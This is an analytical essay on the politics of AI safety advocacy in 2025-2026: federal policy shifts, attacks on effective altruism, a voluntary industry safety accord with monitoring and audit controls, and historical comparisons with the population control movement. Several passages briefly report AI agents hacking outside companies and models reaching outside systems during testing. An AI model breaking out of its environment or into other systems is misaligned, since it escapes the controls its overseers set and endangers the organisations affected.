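The AI safety movement had ties to AI companies before most of those companies' products existed. Campos and Schiff recount that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first groups working on the risk of human extinction from AI, introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, his group's main donor. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

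Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety, because they believed AI could do great good or great harm. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the main reason the movement became caught up in the politics of AI. The movement has especially close links to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who once led Open Philanthropy, works there and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. She and her brother Dario, the chief executive, say they are not effective altruists.

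These connections became a liability for at least one person trying to enter government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the federal centre that evaluates advanced AI models, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. If so, the administration may have objected to Anthropic, with which it had several disputes that year, and not to AI safety in general.

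### From the revoked order to a voluntary review

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies, ordered developers to share safety test results with the government and set up an AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

In February 2025, advocates heard that the US AI Safety Institute might lose many of its staff. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would severely damage the government's ability to study AI safety. The institute survived, but the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from its name.

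Officials concentrated on keeping the United States ahead of other countries in AI. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with that aim, and Trump signed orders to speed up data centre construction and promote exports of American AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). In March 2026 the White House proposed that federal law override state AI laws and that Congress create no new regulator, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

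The administration's approach to testing changed that spring. In April Anthropic launched Mythos, a model that worried officials in Washington and Brussels. On 5 May the federal evaluation centre announced that several leading developers would voluntarily let it examine new models before release, according to an EY client briefing. Later that month Trump postponed signing an order on AI oversight because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead. He signed a version less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to Newsday (2026).

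Under that order, the government can examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before their release, if the developer agrees. PPC Land (2026) said this closely resembled the Biden requirement that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. The resemblance is only partial, because Biden's order required companies to hand over the results of their safety tests, while Trump's voluntary process lets federal evaluators study the model itself. Trump's order also set up a clearinghouse for agencies and companies to share information about software vulnerabilities (CGTN, 2026).

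The administration kept the details of the review confidential. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the details. They argued that the government was gaining early access to very powerful technology, and the power to restrict it, under rules the public could not see. They also argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller ones. The signatories ranged from the liberal Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity, and many had worked on other causes long before AI safety had wealthy donors.

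### The campaign against effective altruism

The next week the administration began attacking effective altruism by name. Heads of AI companies, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, had just called for slower development after AI agents hacked into outside companies. Trump rejected the idea. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

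The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, a Trump adviser who had led the administration's AI policy, described organisations linked to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation.

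A memo followed within days. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that it was circulating inside the White House, though the political adviser who wrote it did not work there. The adviser accused effective altruists of putting foreigners before citizens and "shrimp over families", a reference to their interest in animal welfare. The adviser also brought up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, and named Amodei as one of the people who built the movement. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and Trump because "Dario's a little too weird".

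Effective altruists were an easy target. In a 2024 survey cited by Forlini, 70 per cent of them described themselves as left-leaning, about 69 per cent were men, 75 per cent were white, and the average age was 32. Forlini interpreted the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider public anxiety about AI before it led to legislation. This is plausible, since most of the company heads who had called for a slowdown did not belong to the movement. Officials also found it easier to ridicule effective altruists for worrying about shrimp than to answer Musk, who shared their worry about AI.

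Reporters described posts, television interviews and a memo, but no order or investigation directed at effective altruism's organisations. Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, saw some benefit in the attention. He said in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that people were now curious about the movement and that "we're on an up right now". He cited attendance at a conference in New York in October, though promoting the movement is his job. He also pointed out that the movement still gives much more money to global health and development than to AI.

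### The accord

On 29 September, five days after Curi and Caputo reported on the memo, Amodei signed a safety agreement with Trump. The other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence represented Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI of any kind.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out the four kinds of control that companies agreed to establish:

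- Monitoring of each advanced model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also make sure that models do not break into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether this monitoring works and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
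- A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

Advocates had wanted much of this for years. Campos and Schiff, writing before Trump returned to office, listed independent auditing among the measures the field encouraged its members to pursue. They also traced the word "alignment", meaning that an AI system's goals match what people want, to the small research groups that started the field. Trump, who had called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax, was now asking companies to monitor alignment.

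The advocates' arguments were probably not the main reason. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models had reached outside systems during testing, and Anthropic alone had reported four cases. The wording about hacking closely follows these incidents. But the AI safety field had already worked out remedies, and some of its people worked at the companies that signed.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also preferred to work with the companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

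### The task force and the December deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group adopted its charter later that month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, an official who had publicly condemned the ideology behind AI safety, is one of its vice chairs, so he now helps to oversee an AI safety agreement.

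Trump's remarks in November were consistent with the accord. He would accept controls that companies adopted themselves, but not strict rules that the government enforced. Early in the month, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

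The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed to. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the planned controls include monitoring to make sure models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.

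The most important gap is in the audits. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories are still working out common safety standards, so an auditor hired in December could be checking a company against rules that the company wrote in January. Even so, all six companies accepted outside scrutiny of their safety controls less than three months after officials began denouncing the movement that had argued for it.

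### The federal evaluation centre

The government's ability to check AI models has become less certain. Chris Fall, who replaced Burns at the evaluation centre, resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent institute, became acting director while the administration was still debating AI standards and oversight (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026).

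The centre also stopped publishing its findings. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that officials had ordered it to stop (Budd, 2026). In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, why the centre had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Critics of the administration's secrecy could therefore find support in both parties, though the two politicians' concerns differed slightly.

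In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information.

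The Associated Press then found that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who knew of the discussions and wanted to stay anonymous to protect current staff. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. The earlier Reuters story makes the account more credible because it describes a similar change and originally came from a White House official.

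Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons to please technology companies. The Associated Press gave no example of this, but outsiders would find it hard to notice changes to results that a centre does not publish. Others thought that working closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money.

The centre, whose name now includes "super intelligence" instead of "AI", would benefit from more funding. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart and a fortieth of what Coefficient gave away in 2025. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more support.

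### What advocates have lost

AI safety advocates have lost some of their access to the executive branch. Burns lost his post, officials kept Amodei away from Trump for months, and a coalition of 28 groups had to ask in an open letter for rules that the largest AI companies had already seen. The companies gained access in the same period. Only they signed the accord with Trump, and their representatives met the task force in December. Some of their employees share the advocates' concerns and can raise them internally, but the companies also have products to sell.

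Congress has been more receptive. Curi and Caputo described AI safety as a bipartisan issue there by September, and the questions from Budd and Khanna support this. Both men wanted the evaluation centre to publish its results, which they could support without approving of effective altruism.

The AI safety movement has not lost a large amount of money. The funders in the table expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Reagan could withhold a grant from IPPF, but Trump has no such grant to withhold from these funders. The greater financial risk is still the movement's reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna.

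Trump rejects the idea that AI could take over the world, the fear that brought many of the movement's donors and researchers into the field. But his administration accepts that advanced models can threaten national security, help people make weapons and act in ways their makers did not intend. The White House said in November that Trump had commissioned a report on AI's risks from his science advisers. Advocates can still make the case for testing and audits to this government by talking about hacking and biological weapons, but a case based on human extinction would probably fail.

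The proposals that advanced in 2026, including review before release, outside audits and board oversight, were ones companies could adopt voluntarily. Binding rules and a deliberate slowdown did not advance, and the public now learns less from the government's tests than it did a year earlier. The gains are also easy to undo, since another president could revoke the June order as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's, and any of the six companies could leave the accord without breaking a law.

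## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

In 2023 the AI safety pioneer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that building a superhumanly intelligent AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Within days, Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compared him with Paul Ehrlich. According to the essay, both men forecast doom with great confidence, were joined by respected scientists, and would never name a date by which they would admit they were wrong. Yudkowsky had likened fighting a rogue AI to playing a chess program. The essay rejected the analogy because chess, unlike the real world, has strict limits and lets a program practise millions of times.

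The essay also warned about what governments might do if they believed such forecasts. Yudkowsky wanted them to track sales of AI chips and destroy unauthorised data centres by airstrike. The essay claimed that governments that adopted Ehrlich's ideas had forcibly sterilised people in India and limited families to one child in China. This overstates Ehrlich's influence. India started its national family planning programme 16 years before his book appeared, and both governments designed their own campaigns.

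Scott Alexander's blog post *Galton, Ehrlich, Buck*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses coercion at more length. Francis Galton founded eugenics, and Carrie Buck was an American woman whom officials sterilised with the Supreme Court's approval. A speaker in Alexander's imaginary dialogue blames such abuses on "smug Western elites overly impressed with their own intelligence", and adds that these elites were "just like us". Alexander was writing about eugenics and environmentalism, but the charge could apply to any small group that is sure it knows how to prevent a catastrophe, including AI safety advocates. He still wanted people to be free to discuss dangerous ideas, because he thought a society that bans discussion has more trouble correcting its mistakes.

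Both essays are about error and the harm it can do. They do not explain how a movement gains or loses officials' attention, and Ehrlich's career shows that this is a separate question. He won a MacArthur fellowship and the Crafoord Prize in 1990, long after his famine forecast had failed, and became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 2012. When he died in March 2026, Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) called him "a giant in his field". In November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called him a visionary. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, complained that it had only one paragraph on *The Population Bomb*, which sold 3 million copies. IPPF and UNFPA lost American money over abortion and China, not over Ehrlich's forecasts.

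### Whether Ehrlich's failure bears on AI

Critics of AI safety mostly use the population case to argue that the danger from AI is imaginary. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, James Lewis listed the population bomb among catastrophes that never occurred and called the warnings about AI nonsense. Issues & Insights published the editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* on 11 September 2026, three days before President Trump called the danger a hoax. It compared Ehrlich's forecast of 100 to 200 million starvation deaths a year to a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

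The best reply is that a failed forecast about food is not evidence about AI. In another post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander pointed out that people had worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin until they had hurt many people. Anyone who cites overpopulation as a reason to ignore AI must explain why AI is more like overpopulation than like tobacco, which requires evidence about AI itself. A general rule of disbelieving warnings would work only if false alarms were more common than neglected dangers, which nobody seems to have shown.

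Lewis's own list includes a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people. By his count Covid-19 killed 7 million, so the forecaster overestimated the deaths but was right to worry about a pandemic.

Alexander admitted that his own side sometimes argues in the same way. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but not that superintelligent AI is possible.

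A more careful criticism concerns how such fears spread. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), Ben Landau-Taylor argued that the same pattern had recurred since the First World War. Scholars identify something that could in principle destroy civilisation, and state their assumptions. Some of them then describe how it might happen within a decade or two, and activists and journalists repeat the story without the caveats. Landau-Taylor conceded that if the popular story turns out to be wrong, this may have little bearing on the scholars' argument. But he thought people could be partly excused for confusing the two, because scholars are usually happy to lend the story their authority.

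The demographers of the 1960s and 1970s, who mostly kept their criticism of Ehrlich private, fit this description fairly well. Their silence did not make their own claims about population and income less accurate.

### Eight features compared

The risk of losing access depends on how a movement gets its money and allies, and on who opposes it. The population control movement and AI safety advocacy differ on most of these points.

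| Feature | Population control movement | AI safety advocacy | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of donors | Ford supplied over 40% of the Population Council's budget, 1954–68 | Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the main funders' money in 2025 | Close |
| Government operating money | Essential to the largest service providers | Small, since private donors pay for most of the work | Poor |
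| Organised opponent | Anti-abortion groups with voters and churches | Officials and commentators, with no comparable voters | Poor |
| Rich industry | None with much to lose | AI companies, both allies and targets | None |
| Early tests of expert claims | Famine forecasts failed within about a decade, while claims about income stayed in dispute | Warnings about hacking are testable within months, but extinction is not | Partial |
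| Harm in the movement's name | Forced sterilisation and abortion in countries it had supported | Nothing comparable, though some blame it for speeding up AI | Poor |
| Other governments' support | 123 countries promoted family planning by 1984 | Some support, but the leading companies are American | Partial |
| Time to recover | IPPF regained its grant after eight years | Possibly less than that | Poor |

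### Donors and government money

In both movements, one foundation's change of mind could remove a large share of the private funding. Ford closed its population programme around 1981 and the Rockefeller Foundation left the field in 1999, each under a new president. Neither left because of a hostile government. The equivalent for AI safety would be if Coefficient's main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, decided to support something else.

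The two movements depend on government in different ways. Population work abroad came to rely on American government money, so the Reagan administration could change what a counsellor in Kenya told her patients by attaching a condition to its grants. A president could not use grant conditions to change what an AI safety group says if the group takes no government money.

AI safety advocates are better protected against losing money than the population movement was, but they may suffer more when officials stop listening. IPPF could go on treating patients with Japanese money while the White House ignored it. A group that lobbies the government to require safety tests might keep its whole budget and still achieve nothing, because only the government can impose the requirement.

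### Opponents and the AI industry

The population movement's main opponents could offer a president votes. Every Republican president since Reagan has applied the abortion rule, partly because many Republican voters care strongly about abortion. The people who attacked effective altruism in September 2026 were officials and commentators, and there is no sign that a large group of voters would abandon a president for requiring AI safety tests.

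This makes official hostility towards AI safety easier to reverse. Trump signed an agreement on safety controls with six companies 15 days after he called the danger a hoax, and no bloc of his supporters stood in the way. But AI safety advocates can lose good relations with officials just as easily, because they don't have many voters of their own either.

The population movement also never had to confront a rich industry. Contraceptive manufacturers profited from its work, and few large companies stood to lose from it. AI safety advocates want to restrain some of the most valuable companies in the world, and politicians have reasons to protect those companies. On 19 September Trump promised to "cherish" the AI industry and not to "hinder or stifle" it.

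Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, welcomed that promise. He argued that existing laws, with some changes, could deal with AI because it is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. He claimed that Lina Khan, who enforced competition law under President Biden, had reached much the same position as Trump. But he exaggerated their agreement, because the post he quoted also supported new efforts alongside the enforcement of existing laws.

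Several of the companies' leaders called for slower development in September, so the companies are not simply opponents. Ball (2026) went further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describing the extinction story as one that the industry itself imposes. The companies help spread the story, but they did not invent it. Campos and Schiff traced it to Yudkowsky's institute, which began working on the danger in 2005, five years before DeepMind was founded and ten years before OpenAI.

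Campos and Schiff also found the movement's ties to these companies very unusual, and repeated Alexander's comparison to committed environmentalists being close friends with oil executives. The movement's ties have helped advocates get company leaders to sign public warnings. They may also make its main organisations reluctant to fund work that the companies would consider hostile.

The population case helps little in judging this relationship. The environmental movement is a better precedent because its proposals often obstructed business. According to Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), foundations helped start most of the new environmental groups of the 1960s and early 1970s, but the largest groups later got most of their support from individuals and small donors. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Soon after ChatGPT's release,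 Campos and Schiff described the largest public movement for AI safety as very small and made up overwhelmingly of experts.

### Claims that events can test

Ehrlich put dates on his predictions, so by 1980 anyone could see that they had been wrong. The demographers' narrower claim about incomes took much longer to assess, and economists revised it but did not abandon it.

Events can test the narrower claims about AI before the broader ones. Advocates had warned that AI systems might break into computers, and in 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. These incidents weaken the Pessimists Archive essay's objection about chess, because breaking into a company's network is very different from playing a board game.

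Nobody can safely test the claim about extinction. As Campos and Schiff pointed out, the event would happen only once and nobody could learn from it. If it never happened, that would not show that safety work had prevented it. Environmentalists can measure carbon dioxide or water quality to see whether their efforts are working, but donors to AI safety have to rely on indirect signs and often disagree about what those signs mean.

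Palladium notes that Yudkowsky avoids giving dates for the arrival of superhuman AI, so events cannot refute him as they refuted Ehrlich. But without dates, it is hard to answer a question that Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, asked about the population forecasts: how many years must the world go on not ending before people accept that their reason for predicting its end might have been wrong?

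Near-term risks give AI safety advocates a chance to earn trust, an opportunity the demographers never had. The advocates could quickly lose that trust if they predicted specific incidents that did not happen.

### Harm in the movement's name

Critics of the population movement could cite millions of sterilisations in India and China. Nobody has caused comparable suffering in the name of AI safety, and no government has adopted Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb data centres, so the political adviser's September memo against effective altruists had to rely on shrimp welfare, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried.

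The more serious charge, made partly by people inside the movement, is that it helped create the danger it feared. Critics of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI think it sped up AI development. The grant's defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, or slightly earlier, and that the grant may have bought some influence over the company's approach to safety. Lightcone Infrastructure closed one of its main programmes because it was unsure whether the programme had done more good than harm. Landau-Taylor extends the charge to Yudkowsky, arguing that Yudkowsky's forecasts inspired Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei to start AI companies.

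These effects are hard to prove, and so far they have mattered little politically. That would change if an advanced model caused a disaster. The population movement could say that governments had gone much further than it asked, but AI safety donors would have to explain why they had funded a company building the technology.

### Other governments and the time available

When the United States withdrew its money in the 1980s, Japan and several European governments were already funding the same work and could give more. AI safety also has some foreign support. Britain gives its AI testing body far more money than the American one receives. But the AI safety movement needs Washington most for its authority over American companies. All six signatories of the September accord are American, and a foreign government that wants to examine their models before release needs either their cooperation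 or a law strong enough to compel it. Foreign support would therefore do more to protect AI safety research than to replace influence in Washington.

Other countries' family planning programmes continued during the eight years IPPF went without its American grant. Population also changes slowly, so the movement could lose two presidential terms and still face much the same problem afterwards. AI safety advocates may not have that long. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, came out in 2025, when its authors' median forecasts for AI with general human-level abilities ranged from 2028 to 2032. An eight-year exclusion starting now would last until late 2034, after all of those dates.

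If the forecasts are wrong, advocates will have more time but probably less credibility. Landau-Taylor estimated that people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse after 20 to 30 years. This is a rough guess based on a handful of cases that he described only briefly. The estimate is also about the public, and officials may lose interest much sooner.

### One case, chosen for its outcome

People looking for a warning are drawn to the population control movement because it lost elite access. Its history can show how that happened, but not how often movements with few donors and little public following lose access.

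In a hypothetical group of 40 movements, 20 rely on a few donors and 20 have large memberships, and five of each kind lose their access to government within 30 years. The source of the money makes no difference in this example. But a historian who studied only one of the donor-funded failures would find a few rich foundations, no organised voters and a hostile president, and could easily blame the foundations and the missing voters.

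To avoid this mistake, one must also look at movements that kept their access. Muehlhauser, who worked for Open Philanthropy, chose cases that had useful written histories and seemed to resemble AI risk research as it stood in 2016. His list therefore included both successes and failures. One success, the conservative legal movement, had much in common with the population control movement.

### The conservative legal movement

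Its members were lawyers, scholars and donors who wanted to end the dominance of liberal ideas in American courts and law schools. A fairly small number of foundations supplied much of the money, and it worked through professors, judges and officials more than through public campaigns. Muehlhauser drew mainly on a 2008 history by Steven Teles.

Like the population movement's founders, these donors began by training people. Henry Manne, a legal scholar, raised money for seminars that taught economics to federal judges, about 40 per cent of whom had attended one by 1990. The John M. Olin Foundation paid for centres at leading law schools. Between 1985 and 1989, it and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics, the use of economic reasoning to study legal rules. Of the 33 economics students who took law degrees on Olin fellowships, 16 became academics.

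The conservative legal movement also had failures. Its first law firms were organised by region and depended on local businesses, which abandoned free-market principles when a government policy benefited them. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost everything conservatives had built in the law. He wanted them to rely less on business, compete in universities and accept that results would take a long time. Many donors moved their money accordingly over the following years. One beneficiary was the Federalist Society, which conservative law students had founded in the early 1980s to hold debates and conferences. The contacts people made there later helped conservatives find candidates for judgeships and government posts.

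This history suggests that relying on a few donors is not enough to make a movement lose its access. Both movements also built their fields by training experts and placing them in influential jobs, but the results were very different. One likely reason is that a new president cannot remove federal judges, who serve for life, or the many professors who have tenure, whereas population specialists often worked in or for agencies that took their instructions and budgets from the president. In May 2025 Trump complained that the Federalist Society had given him bad advice on judges, but the judges he had appointed stayed in office.

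Other explanations are just as plausible. The conservative legal movement belonged to the Republican coalition, so it could expect to regain influence whenever Republicans won. The population movement had supporters in both parties but no secure place in either when Reagan turned against its argument. Business interests may also have mattered, since Muehlhauser thought companies had paid for a larger share of conservative legal work than of liberal legal work. Willingness to accept criticism explains less than it might seem to, because John D. Rockefeller 3rd publicly called for a reappraisal of his own movement in 1974, and many of its specialists felt betrayed.

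Muehlhauser warned that he had wanted to spend less than ten hours on this history. The main problem is that one failure and one success can disprove a simple rule but cannot show which of their many differences mattered, and more reading would not solve it.

Muehlhauser's study of molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom, suggests another way to lose access. Eric Drexler, who founded the field, had spent years explaining it to the public. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme in the early 2000s, it mostly left him out and supported more conventional chemistry and materials science, though private donors continued to support him and his allies. Many scientists doubted that his machines could work. Muehlhauser thought Drexler and his allies had also antagonised chemists by seeking publicity before doing much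 technical work and by disparaging chemistry.

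## What AI safety advocates could learn from the case

In 2025, the policy commentator Anton Leicht advised AI safety's donors not to build a popular movement. *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* appeared about two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which took their warning about extinction to general readers. Leicht argued that the field had two political assets, its reputation for expertise and genuine public support for regulating AI. He thought a movement organised with the field's own money would put both at risk.

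Leicht's first worry was that movements hold together around simple demands, while useful demands on AI keep changing with the technology. A campaign to halt AI development at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, would have nothing workable to ask for now. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone can see whether fewer people die. A fall in the risk of extinction isn't visible in this way, so Leicht expected members to drift towards grievances with more obvious remedies, such as lost jobs or dislike of technology companies.

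The population movement's goals changed even though its main remedy, contraception, stayed the same for decades and governments published birth rates, the kind of measure that AI safety lacks. The movement had no mass membership that could take it over. Foundation staff and organised women's groups changed its aims, largely by persuading a few donors and officials, so keeping a movement small doesn't guarantee that it will keep its purpose.

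Leicht's second worry was astroturfing, or passing off paid campaigning as spontaneous public feeling. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, after Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn had taken up public opposition to it. Leicht thought the opposition worked because senators believed it was real. A politician cares about 5,000 members of an anti-AI group mainly because many other voters may feel the same way. If donors recruited those members, their support is much weaker evidence of what other voters think.

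The population case supports him on this point. In the 1960s the movement itself drafted the statement on family planning that heads of state issued. It used the statement as proof that poor countries agreed, until many of their governments rejected American birth-rate goals at Bucharest.

He also feared guilt by association. Radical activists can help moderates, but only if people can tell the two apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both. The population movement had this problem with Paul Ehrlich and Zero Population Growth, whose alarms its demographers disliked but did not publicly correct. Yet the alarming newspaper advertisements that Hugh Moore and William Draper bought probably helped to increase USAID's population budget before public alarm became an embarrassment to the movement. Staying small hasn't protected AI safety from guilt by association. In September, its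 critics attacked it over its links to shrimp welfare and Sam Bankman-Fried, neither of which came from a protest movement.

Leicht recommended several narrow groups, each speaking for particular people on a particular issue, instead of one broad movement. His example was Encode, which combined its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against child sexual abuse material. The anti-abortion groups of 1984 are good evidence for this idea. They had one main demand and members who would vote on it, and they defeated a cause that most Americans supported in polls.

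### The case for ordinary supporters

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the AI news site Transformer in spring 2026, made the opposite argument ("normies" are people outside the field). It said that advocates had already tried relying on a few well-connected experts, and that this was not working. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that Congress would pass AI laws one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turned up would shape them. He thought safety arguments could never outweigh the industry's money unless advocates joined forces with groups that had power of their own.

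The article's contributors wanted to start with what people already worry about, such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, said his main concern was extinction but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Leicht replied that a movement that campaigned on everything would drop the one concern that ought to be central. The article countered that extinction already came last among the public's worries about AI, so it might need a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

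The events of 1984 support McCoy, because the population movement had friends in Congress but no voters who would punish the president. They can't show that recruiting voters would have worked, because the movement never seriously tried to recruit them to support foreign aid. AI safety advocates would have an easier task in one respect, since many of the people who may lose work to AI can vote in American elections, while the women who used American-funded clinics could not.

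Public campaigning also carries risks that quiet lobbying avoids. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired Sherman to lead its public engagement and parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. He said he regretted the wording. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in the public chat of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that organised politics gives angry people something better to do, and noted that decades of climate activism had not led to comparable violence against oil executives.

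### Opinion, votes and organisation

Americans' dislike of AI is easy to document. How many of them would vote or organise because of it is much less clear.

| Evidence | Finding | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic poll, 2025 | Extinction came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group | Priorities |
| NBC News poll, reported in spring 2026 | Voters' net view of AI was worse than of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency | Opinion |
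| NBC exit poll, November 2026 | 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote | What voters say moved them |
| Local ballot measures, November 2026 | 40 of 41 went against the data centre industry | Actual votes |
| Stop the AI Race protest, San Francisco, March 2026 | Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came | Willingness to turn out |

The first two findings and the protest turnout come from Transformer. The November results appear in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Higher Ground Institute.

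The exit poll seems to show the kind of voting constituency that the population movement lacked, but its question combined AI with data centres. A voter angry about a noisy building near a school would have given the same answer as one afraid of extinction. The ballot measures are firmer evidence because people voted directly on data centres, but they were held where opponents were strong enough to force a vote, and they concerned the buildings rather than the safety of the models that run in them.

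Several political committees tried to turn these feelings into election results. Most were super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First, whose main backers include Anthropic, favours stricter rules.

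By Gage's count, committees that favoured safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million on the industry's side. A different tracker's total for all AI super PACs is $79 million. The safety side therefore wasn't short of money, and some of its largest expenditures failed.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, roughly a third of the total on Gage's list for the safety and populist committees. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not get a friendlier candidate by defeating him.

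In November Leading the Future also lost its largest bet on a competitive race. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". But most Republicans either network backed in the closest races also lost, which suggests party mattered more than AI policy. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credited anger over data centres with helping the Democrats win Congress.

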